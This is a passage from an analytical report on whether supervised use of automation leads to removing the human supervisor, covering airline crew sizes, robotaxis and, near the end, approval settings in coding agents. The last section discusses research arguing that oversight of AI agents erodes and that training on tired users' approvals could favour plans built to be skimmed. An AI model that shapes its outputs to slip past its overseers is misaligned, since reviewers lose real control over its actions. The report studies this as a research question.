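| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747 accounted for most of it. Two-person crews had fewer crew-related accidents per departure but more per hour. Their flights averaged about 55 minutes, against about an hour and 50 minutes for three-person crews, so they made more takeoffs and landings per hour. The task force preferred the per-departure rate because most accidents happen near airports.

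Other records were just as hard to interpret. In voluntary reports of near-collisions that a three-person crew had noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is close to the 33% we would expect if all three were equally good lookouts, and the pilots might have seen the aircraft without help. Two-person crews seemed to report straying from their assigned altitude more often, but the reports didn't record crew size, so many had to be classified by guesswork.

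The task force concluded unanimously that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that adding a third "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It expected the same to be true of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, subject to certification. It also recommended better tests of workload and a role for ordinary airline pilots in certification.

The task force called the safety records of two- and three-person crews statistically indistinguishable, and inferred that two-person crews were "at least as safe". This doesn't quite follow. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three, so the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to about 40% above it. Still, two-person jets had made more than 19 million departures, so any large disadvantage would probably have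 shown up.

### Habit, cost and evidence

The task force noticed that pilots in three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those in two-person crews tended to think they were. These are impressions from conversations, and pilots also had jobs to protect. But if familiarity did change their minds, it did so after their airlines had removed the third person, whereas the fourth premise requires acceptance to come first.

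Cost was a more obvious motive, since an airline with two-person crews has fewer salaries to pay. McLucas and colleagues thought it unfair to explain the dispute only by profit on one side and jobs on the other, because neither side would gain from crashes. Even so, airlines and manufacturers asked for smaller crews, and regulators allowed them once manufacturers had shown that two people could do the work.

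Passengers had little part in the decision to remove the flight engineer. Airlines, manufacturers, trade associations and unions testified, but no passenger group did, although some members of the public wrote letters. The case therefore offers little support for the idea that public acceptance leads to the removal of supervisors. The change also left two pilots in the cockpit to check each other.

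### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Manufacturers now want to let one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, an arrangement they call extended minimum-crew operations. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that crew members can rest in turn, and the new arrangement would let them carry fewer. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, might follow. In both cases, someone would still supervise the automation.

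Airliners already fly for short periods with only one pilot awake. European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up fully. The new proposal involves periods of 120 to 150 minutes, according to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

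*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios used to test how crews would manage, both run in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. In one, a passenger became steadily more ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. One pilot faced the problem alone and decided when to call the other back. The returning pilot then had to wait 15 minutes before helping with any decision, because people who have just woken up often think poorly.

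Most participants found that rule hard to follow, and several called a fixed waiting period unrealistic. Captains were especially unlikely to wait while a first officer dealt with an emergency. The resting pilots had been in a briefing room or coffee bar, so this experiment couldn't test how well pilots think after sleep. A separate experiment found no effect of recent sleep on performance after a rest period was cut short, but it had few participants. Earlier research suggests that grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes.

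Crews in that experiment also had trouble working together again after the rest period, partly because the resting pilot had lost track of the flight. This is the out-of-the-loop problem with a person flying instead of a machine. A good briefing system might help, but Rutten and colleagues couldn't estimate how much because the manufacturers didn't give them details of the systems they had in mind.

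EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for flying with only one pilot awake. Its concerns were fatigue, grogginess after sleep, detecting when a pilot is incapacitated, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and pilots' physical needs, such as toilet breaks. The agency did not find that the change would cause more crashes. In 1981, the absence of a clear difference in safety had been enough to approve smaller crews, but those crews already had a long record. Manufacturers have no comparable record for flying with one pilot awake.

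If each pilot were unable to respond for one minute in every 1,000, at random and independently of the other, both would be unable to respond for one minute in a million. A flight with one pilot would therefore be without a responsive pilot a thousand times as often as a flight with two. The real benefit of a second pilot is smaller, because pilots who have worked through the same night are likely to be tired at the same time.

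Pilot fatigue seems to be common. Walsh (2026), in *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots*, reports that nearly 77% of surveyed pilots had microsleeps, or brief involuntary lapses into sleep, in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and opposes smaller crews, ran the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer it. The figure supports carrying a second pilot, but it also suggests that the second pilot isn't always alert.

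### The dispute in late 2026

EASA has postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and to prove its benefits first with two pilots on board. Airbus is expected to continue its research (AFM.aero, 2025, *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*). EASA is now working towards specific requirements for artificial intelligence in different areas of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

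The US FAA has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*).

Union opposition has also spread beyond pilots. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in December 2026 that it was joining the pilots' campaign on behalf of cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and others. Its member unions had voted in 2024 to oppose any cut in crew requirements.

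Cutting the crew from two pilots to one would end the cross-checking between them, which the earlier cut from three crew members to two did not. ALPA fought for the third crew member before accepting two, which shows that unions can be too cautious about crew size, but that doesn't make them wrong to campaign against this reduction.

### What passengers would accept

ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, says in the ITF announcement that passengers "won't accept" losing the second pilot, but he cites no survey. Avi-Go's *Study Finds Trust Is Key Factor in Passenger Acceptance of AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes a survey of 258 people about flying on AI-controlled aircraft. People who trusted the technology more also considered it more useful, and trust was central to whether they intended to fly on such aircraft.

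This supports a link between trust and acceptance, but it doesn't show whether acceptance would change how many pilots airlines employ, or whether people's trust came from decades of flying on planes with autopilots. Most passengers rarely know when the autopilot is on, and they can't learn much about its reliability from a smooth flight. A better survey would track people's answers over many years and ask separately about one pilot, no pilots, and a pilot on the ground.

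Passengers may have more influence through airlines' fear of losing them. An airline allowed to fly with one pilot could still keep two if enough customers would otherwise switch to a competitor. In that case, growing acceptance among passengers would make removing the second pilot more likely, as the premise predicts. No large airline has faced this choice so far, because regulators haven't allowed single-pilot flights.

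### When the aircraft takes over

Some aircraft already act without the pilot's consent. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, levels its wings, pulls up hard and then gives control back. It acts on its own because the pilot may have lost consciousness in a tight turn or may not know which way is up, and so may be unable to respond to a warning.

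*Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, credits the system with saving ten pilots in nine F-16s by August 2020. Pilots can override it or switch it off, so the Air Force needed them to trust it enough to leave it on.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about how that trust formed. Their trust depended most on the system not interfering when it wasn't needed. Engineers had asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would annoy them. The system therefore waits until a pilot would normally have acted, but still leaves enough room to clear the ground.

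The test pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS because they had seen it work reliably, a display showed them when it was about to act, and it used the same manoeuvre they would have. Their trust rested on tests, design and explanation as well as repeated use, whereas in the on-ramp hypothesis people trust automation because nothing has gone wrong while they were supervising it.

However, Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might come to trust the system too much and fly more aggressively. The display could help them do so by showing how close they could get to the ground. Ho, Sadler and colleagues examined this among operational F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). After the first year, they judged that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately and kept a healthy scepticism, but they too found that the display might change how pilots flew.

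Fighter pilots also seem to judge each machine separately. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that a bad experience with one simulated drone did not reduce their trust in similar ones. Lee's plant operators behaved the same way. Both findings are about whether distrust spreads, though, and the on-ramp hypothesis depends on trust spreading.

Garmin's emergency autoland for light aircraft can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot is incapacitated, and a passenger can start it by pressing a button. Skies' *The barriers to single-pilot operations* (2025) discusses it among the technologies that might one day support a lone airline pilot. It could address EASA's concern about pilot incapacitation, but an emergency system for a small aircraft only has to be safer than having nobody able to fly, which is a much easier standard to meet than matching two airline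 pilots on every flight.

### What pilots forget

A supervisor is a useful backup only if she can still do the job. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, with and without automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew without the autopilot to stay in practice, but only two also switched off the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer.

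The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

Instrument failures caused similar problems. When the experimenters made all the airspeed readings wrong, every pilot said something was amiss, but 15 of the 16 still slowed down until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose as they should, but only five added thrust.

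Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow the automation. That is plausible, but less skilled pilots may also be more easily distracted. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost.

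The copilot in the simulator worked for the experimenters and had instructions not to point out mistakes or suggest solutions. In a real cockpit, a colleague might have caught many of these errors. The results therefore point to risks in flying alone as well as in automation.

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that this won't be enough if pilots just follow the flight director. They recommend practicing flying without it, along with either regular practice at navigating and diagnosing failures or more active monitoring of the automation. If airlines neglect this, pilots could become less useful as supervisors, which would strengthen the case for removing them even if nobody trusted the automation more.

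### What keeps the second pilot in place

The savings from removing a pilot are small compared with the cost of a crash. Suppose a pilot costs $200 an hour and a crash costs $1 billion. On a flight with 160 passengers, removing one pilot saves $1.25 per passenger per hour. The airline comes out ahead only if the change adds less than one crash in every five million flight hours:

200 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 / 5,000,000

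By the 3/n rule for clean records, it would take about 15 million hours without a crash to show that the rate is that low. Two-person jets in the US had flown a little over 17 million hours by the time of the 1981 task force, but they flew those hours after the FAA had approved them. Regulators could approve one-pilot flying in the same way, using workload tests and simulations, but they would have to accept more uncertainty than they now seem willing to.

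Accident investigations also tend to add to pilots' duties. After the 1972 Everglades crash, airlines added the altitude callout and kept the same crew size. Yet investigations provide little evidence about how many pilots an aircraft needs. McLucas and his colleagues reviewed the files on the 74 crew-related accidents and found that none of the investigators had considered crew size as a cause. Crash files also leave out the flights that pilots saved. NASA and the FAA have tried to fill that gap by studying pilots' actions in different crew configurations, according to Flight Safety Foundation.

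Certification has probably done the most to keep a second pilot in the cockpit, since an airline can't remove one without permission, however much its passengers trust the autopilot. Unions have mostly affected the timing of crew reductions, as the long dispute over the 737 shows. Passengers' influence is harder to judge because nobody has offered them a large airliner with one pilot.

Aviation therefore gives little support to the fourth premise. A century of supervised use has not been enough to remove the supervisor, although greater acceptance might still help if regulators were satisfied. A taxi company also has a much stronger financial incentive than an airline to remove the human operator, because it has to cover a driver's pay from the fares of one or two passengers at a time.

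## Two routes to cars without a supervising driver

Some cars, unlike airliners, already operate with no supervisor on board. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs thousands of taxis with nobody behind the wheel and chose not to sell a supervised system to the public. Tesla has sold a supervised system for years while promising that its customers' cars would later drive unsupervised. The fourth premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that users' trust helps bring about the supervisor's removal. If so, Tesla's many experienced users should have given it an advantage.

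### Google's trial with its own staff

Google originally planned a supervised product too. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters that the company had envisioned a system for highways as a quick way to market, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*. Drivers would have had to take over in tricky situations.

By the autumn of 2012, Google thought its software was good enough for people outside the team to try. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how volunteers from Google's staff used Lexus cars for their commutes. They drove to the freeway and merged by hand, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention and knew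 that cameras were filming them.

In the following weeks, one volunteer turned around at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Others texted or put on makeup, and one fell asleep, which led Google to end the trial, according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*. The system was Level 2 by the SAE standard because the volunteers had to watch the road throughout, although CleanTechnica (2017) calls it Level 3.

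Chris Urmson, who directed the project at the time, said that 140 employees had tested the cars (Fortune, 2016). A few alarming clips don't show how many of them neglected the road, and people also text and put on makeup in ordinary cars. But these volunteers had made a written promise to their employer, which was filming them, and some still broke it within weeks.

Urmson also described a Porsche owner who had called the project "stupid" and joined only because he loved gadgets. After using the car, the man didn't want to give it back, and said he had learned that he was a terrible driver. The on-ramp hypothesis describes this kind of change in attitude, though he was supposed to supervise this car. Part of the change was that he lost confidence in his own driving. Lee's plant operators were also more likely to use automation when they lost confidence in their own abilities.

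Google concluded that "people trust technology very quickly once they see it works" and then find it difficult to switch in and out of driving. It considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but knew of research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. Some drivers in another study took up to 17 seconds, during which a car at 65 miles an hour travels almost 500 metres. Google decided instead to build cars that needed no human intervention. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive, which a supervised car can't do.

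Google removed the supervisor because its staff volunteers had come to trust the car too much to supervise it well, not because they were willing to ride without a supervisor, as the premise suggests. One could still call this an on-ramp, since experience with a supervised car led to an unsupervised one. But under the hypothesis, overtrust will lead people to accept automation before it is ready, whereas Google treated overtrust as a reason not to release a product.

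### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo's own staff supervised its cars during development. The company took ten years to cover its first 10 million autonomous miles, Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. It still puts a specialist in the car when it introduces a new vehicle model. In the cities it was preparing to open in July 2026, it planned to have employees ride without the specialist before admitting the public.

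By September the service was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg estimates that the fleet includes more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The ten largest fleets total at least 3,600 cars. In October, Waymo announced almost 250 more square miles of coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

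*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures from California's regulator. Passengers took 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. The cars still count as unsupervised because nobody has to watch them continuously and be ready to grab the wheel, although remote staff now do some of the work that a person in the car used to do.

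Waymo's safety analysis covers 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction was 95%. We can work back from the first two figures to the approximate totals:

expected with human drivers = 841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

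actual = 1,026 − 841 ≈ 185

The 1,026 is an estimate and could be wrong, but even if human drivers would have had only half as many, or 513, Waymo's 185 would still be 64% lower. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could be injured, whereas Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their California miles in the third quarter. Injuries may therefore have fallen partly because many of the cars were empty, though this can't explain the 93% fall in crashes that injured pedestrians.

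The evidence on deaths is weaker. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, and Waymo had driven about that far in total. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The record supports driverless taxis on those roads, but provides little evidence about how safe a privately owned car would be on a snowy mountain pass.

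Waymo expanded while most Americans still told pollsters they were wary of driverless cars, which counts against the fourth premise. A taxi company only needs to persuade enough people to fill its cars. In Houston, for example, Waymo had carried more than 100,000 people from its waiting list before it opened the service to everyone in August. None of those passengers needed experience supervising a self-driving car.

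Waymo also needed permission and insurance. In August, California's regulator approved its expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo is working with Allianz Partners on insurance, claims and safety research for its planned launches in London and Munich.

### Tesla's timetable

Elon Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas for about a decade. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) lists several, and Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) adds the targets for the end of 2025.

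| Target date | What Musk or Tesla promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Full autonomy | Customers' cars still needed a supervisor in late 2026 |
| 2020 | A million robotaxis | The first robotaxi rides began in June 2025 |
| June 2025 | Unsupervised Full Self-Driving | Robotaxis began work in Austin with safety monitors on board |
| End of 2025 | Robotaxis in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, without monitors in much of Austin | Austin's fleet seemed to be running without monitors by August 2026 |
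| Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Tesla moved the target in October 2026 |
| Middle of 2027 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Not yet due |

When Musk introduced the fourth-quarter target in April 2026, he said "I'm just guessing here". In October, Tesla told investors that customers' cars would drive unsupervised by the "middle of next year". Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, takes this to mean the second quarter of 2027. Tesla has missed so many dates that the new one is weak evidence of when customers' cars will drive unsupervised.

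Tesla also said in October that it hopes to deliver Cybercabs, its two-seat cars with no steering wheel or pedals, to customers by the end of 2026. Dow points out that buyers couldn't use the car until Tesla supplied software to drive it. Acceptance would matter more for these sales than it does for taxis, because customers would have to be willing to buy a car they can't drive.

### Robotaxis without monitors

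Tesla began its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, each with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Musk wanted to add customers' cars later, but said the service first had to work with vehicles "fully under our control" (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

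In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only rates worse than one incident in about 127,000 miles. Human drivers crash about once every 262,000 miles, including estimated unreported crashes. Robotaxis that crashed as often as human drivers would therefore have about a 23% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash. The word "notable" may also exclude minor collisions.

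Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that it did not specify whether the total included supervised miles.

The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Kothari cites a count of more than 1,300 vehicles from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that relies on public data and rider reports. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, found that riders had logged only 518 of the Cybercabs registered in Texas by late November. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, reported that only eight of Tesla's robotaxis had been active in Austin over a seven-day period in September. The fleet has probably grown a lot since then, but a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

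The vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states do. The law explains this pattern better than public trust does, since people in those two states are unlikely to trust Teslas much more than Californians do when California has plenty of Tesla owners.

### How supervised use helps Tesla

Tesla's supervised customers can help it remove the driver even if their views don't change, partly by producing data. According to TechSpot, Musk's strategy depends on cheaper hardware, a large number of cars and the data those cars collect. In January 2026, he said Tesla needed 10 billion miles of data. In 2025, customers in North America drove about 1.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving on Tesla's newer hardware. At that rate, they would cover Waymo's 270 million miles in less than two months.

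A supervised mile is weaker evidence of safety than an unsupervised one, because the driver may have prevented a crash, but it can still help engineers find the system's mistakes. For this purpose, a sceptical driver who often corrects the car may be more useful than a trusting one who never intervenes.

Subscriptions also bring in money. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.28 million active subscriptions, up from 0.85 million a year earlier. By the third quarter there were 1.74 million, according to *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives* (Lambert, 2026). At the regular price of $99 a month, these would bring in about $172 million a month, but actual revenue is lower because Tesla has given some new-car buyers a free year.

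Tesla's subscriptions roughly doubled between early 2025 and autumn 2026 while the company kept postponing unsupervised driving in customers' cars, so a lack of willing users did not cause the delay.

Musk also has a personal incentive both to sell the supervised product and to remove the driver, regardless of what customers think of either. His pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes targets of 10 million active subscriptions and a million robotaxis in operation.

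Trial drives are closer to what the hypothesis describes. Since 28 October, people renting cars through Turo have been able to search for Teslas with Full Self-Driving switched on. Turo's chief executive said most travellers had had little opportunity to try driver assistance. Tesla presumably hopes some renters will like it enough to subscribe, which would be a change in attitude, but they would be accepting a supervised system.

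Users with better-calibrated trust would provide most of these benefits too. Trust still matters somewhat, because people who thought the system was dangerous would cancel their subscriptions. But a driver who knows where the car fails, and watches it closely there, pays the same $99 and supplies as many miles as one who overtrusts it. Tesla's supervised business therefore doesn't depend on the unwarranted trust in the hypothesis.

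### The safety file for Europe

Tesla has also used its customers' driving to persuade regulators. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 after 18 months of work that covered 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and more than 400 requirements, according to Popa. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia then accepted the Dutch certificate without running their own tests.

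Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard of evidence for the approval, compares the collision rates of North American customers using Full Self-Driving with those of two groups driving Teslas manually. One group drove cars with automatic emergency braking and other active safety features, and the other drove early Teslas without them.

| Type of road | Fewer major collisions than manual driving with safety features | Fewer major collisions than manual driving without them |
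|---|---|---|
| Main roads carrying through traffic | 69% | 90% |
| Busier local roads in towns | 50% | 74% |
| Minor local roads | 40% | 71% |

The last column is less informative because it compares new cars with some of the oldest Teslas on the road. Tesla argues that these older Teslas are closer to the average car, which is over 12 years old in both Europe and North America. This is a fair way to estimate what happens when someone replaces an old car with a new one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Full Self-Driving. The first comparison is better for that.

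Even the first comparison has a serious weakness, which Tesla acknowledges. The company separated its data by road type but did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Owners decide when to switch the system on, and they may prefer to drive themselves when conditions are difficult.

Suppose that on a certain type of road, easy miles bring one collision per million and hard miles five, whoever is driving. Owners use the system for miles that are 90% easy, while half of their manual miles are easy. The number of collisions per million miles would be:

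with the system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4

manual: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0

The system would appear to reduce collisions by 53%, close to Tesla's figure for busier local roads, even if it had no effect. Owners would have to be very selective in using it for this to explain the whole reduction, and Full Self-Driving may well prevent some collisions. Tesla describes its results as "observational associations", not causal estimates.

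Tesla's own engineering drivers also tested the system over more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries, and Tesla reports no collisions due to the system's performance. These tests reduce the selection problem, but engineering drivers probably supervise the system better than ordinary owners do.

The evidence that drivers stayed attentive is weaker. Tesla reports that its monitoring system issued a warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes, and takes this as a sign of high attentiveness. But a lack of warnings shows only that the monitor detected no lapse, and Popa reports that some owners defeat it with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. Tesla also argues that its driving system does not make drivers complacent, because drivers in Europe made at least one safety check before more than 90% of lane changes. Those drivers, too, were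 engineers, so this can't show what customers do after a year of use.

Critics can't easily check how RDW, the Dutch authority, dealt with these problems. Popa reports that RDW has kept its assessment confidential since Tesla asked it to in 2024. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect technical details, but RDW could publish its reasoning about the collision rates without revealing how the software works.

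Tesla's application is the closest example of supervised use leading to looser supervision. Among other exemptions, Tesla asked to stop requiring hands on the wheel when a camera can monitor the driver, and to let the car start manoeuvres even while it is warning an inattentive driver. A good record under supervision can therefore become an argument for requiring less of it. But Tesla gave the regulator collision statistics as evidence, and that argument does not depend on whether owners trust the car.

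The approval also doesn't bring Europe much closer to cars without a driver. Tesla attributes the low collision rates to the combination of the system, driver monitoring and "the driver's ability to take over control". A regulator deciding whether to remove the driver would need to know how the system performs without a driver ready to take over.

### Level 3, the middle step

If drivers came to accept automation gradually, Level 3 would be an obvious next purchase for someone used to Level 2. The German drivers who tried Mercedes's Level 3 system were keen to use it afterwards, but Mercedes and BMW are both dropping Level 3 for now.

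People who enjoy a system in a borrowed car may not pay for it, and the version those drivers tried was of little use outside traffic jams. A carmaker could let it run at higher speeds, but the car would travel further while the driver got ready to take over. Google gave up its highway assistant because of this problem. The manufacturer's legal risk also depends partly on how quickly its customers respond.

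Waymo skipped Level 3, and Tesla seems to plan to do the same. Removing the driver is a harder engineering problem, but it avoids the handover from car to driver and saves a taxi company the driver's pay. A Level 3 car still needs a licensed driver in the seat, so its buyer gets only some free time.

### What moved deployment

The two histories are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fourth premise. Waymo had no customers who supervised its cars and Tesla has had more than a million, yet Waymo has driven at least 27 times as many driverless miles. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Waymo started earlier, uses more sensors and limits its cars to mapped areas. But it shows that a company can remove the driver without first getting the public used to supervised driving, and that having many customers who supervise their cars is not enough by itself.

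Engineering seems to have mattered most. Once both companies judged their software good enough, they removed the supervisor, first from vehicles they operated themselves in limited areas. The law then affected where they could do this, as suggested by how Tesla's robotaxis are concentrated in Texas and Florida.

Liability helps explain why customers' cars come last. In its European file, Tesla describes an SAE level as "fundamentally a delineation of responsibility". Even an owner who trusts her car completely is responsible for supervising it until Tesla takes over. Tesla then has to answer for how its customers' cars drive on any road where it allows unsupervised use, including cars it doesn't maintain.

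Users' trust could still have a smaller effect that isn't visible in these histories. Politicians may find it easier to allow driverless cars if many voters like their Teslas, and people who already use the supervised system may be the first to order a Cybercab. Researchers could test for this by comparing cities where the same robotaxi service opened at about the same time. If more people used it where Full Self-Driving was already common, even after accounting for income and enthusiasm for technology, that would be some evidence for the premise. It would be stronger evidence if a company removed the driver earlier, or a legislature allowed it earlier, because of that demand.

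## Whether users of AI assistants follow the same pattern

The fifth premise of the on-ramp hypothesis is that AI assistants are enough like cars and cockpits for the rest of the argument to apply. Coding agents are the best place to test this because millions of people supervise them and the software records what those people do.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent chooses the steps. Before it runs a command, changes a file or connects to an outside service, the agent may stop, show the user the planned action and ask for approval. The user can approve or reject the action, and can usually also approve all future actions of that kind or turn off the requests entirely.

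A Level 2 car steers and brakes continuously without asking, so a user who approves every action supervises more tightly than a driver does.

| How the agent works | What the user does | Closest driving level |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before each action | Approves or rejects it | None |
| Acts without asking | Watches, and interrupts if necessary | Level 2 |
| Acts without asking, but stops when unsure | Answers when it stops | Level 3 |
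| Acts without asking until it has finished | Checks the result | Level 4, with an inspection afterwards |

A user who switches off the approval requests can therefore still supervise the agent. If she reads the output as it appears and is ready to interrupt, she is in roughly the same position as a Tesla driver. If she goes to lunch, nobody is supervising the agent in real time, even though the setting is the same. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed.

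### Who has argued that assistants lead to agents

Andrej Karpathy, who used to run Tesla's AI team, compared AI assistants with cars in a 2025 talk about what he called the "autonomy slider". Latent Space's summary of the talk lists a coding tool's settings, from completing a line of code to full agent mode, beside "Tesla Autopilot: Level 1 to Level 4". (Autopilot is Level 2 by the SAE standard.) Karpathy's idea was that people should move the slider in either direction to suit the job. He was describing how to design products, and did not predict that users would drift towards one end.

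*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a more favourable version of the on-ramp, "graduated autonomy". Developers would relax approval requirements once an agent had shown it was reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This would be warranted if the developers' performance data show what the agent does when nobody corrects it.

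Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) take the pessimistic view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who have to approve one request after another stop reading. They also do less of the work themselves, so they gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. This is Bainbridge's irony of automation applied to office work, and Mitchell and colleagues cite her for it.

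Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions, a step that has no equivalent in Bainbridge's chemical plants. If a tired user approves a plan because the explanation is fluent, and the company counts her approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to skim. Those plans would make the next user even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" feedback loop and don't show that it has happened.

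Unlike the on-ramp hypothesis, their argument doesn't require the user to trust the agent. Someone who thinks the agent is mediocre can still approve its two-hundredth request of the day without reading it. In this report's terms, they mainly predict more reliance and less ability to supervise.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that these help but take attention that users no longer have. The third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has shown that it will, and that safety rules require oversight now.

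The reply about adaptation is only partly convincing, because if agents improve quickly, people have less time to adapt but may also have less to check. Some of the evidence for lost skills also comes from people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Another reply comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has rather than let its abilities determine it. On that view, whether users come to supervise less depends a good deal on the settings developers give them.

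### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

The largest set of data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.

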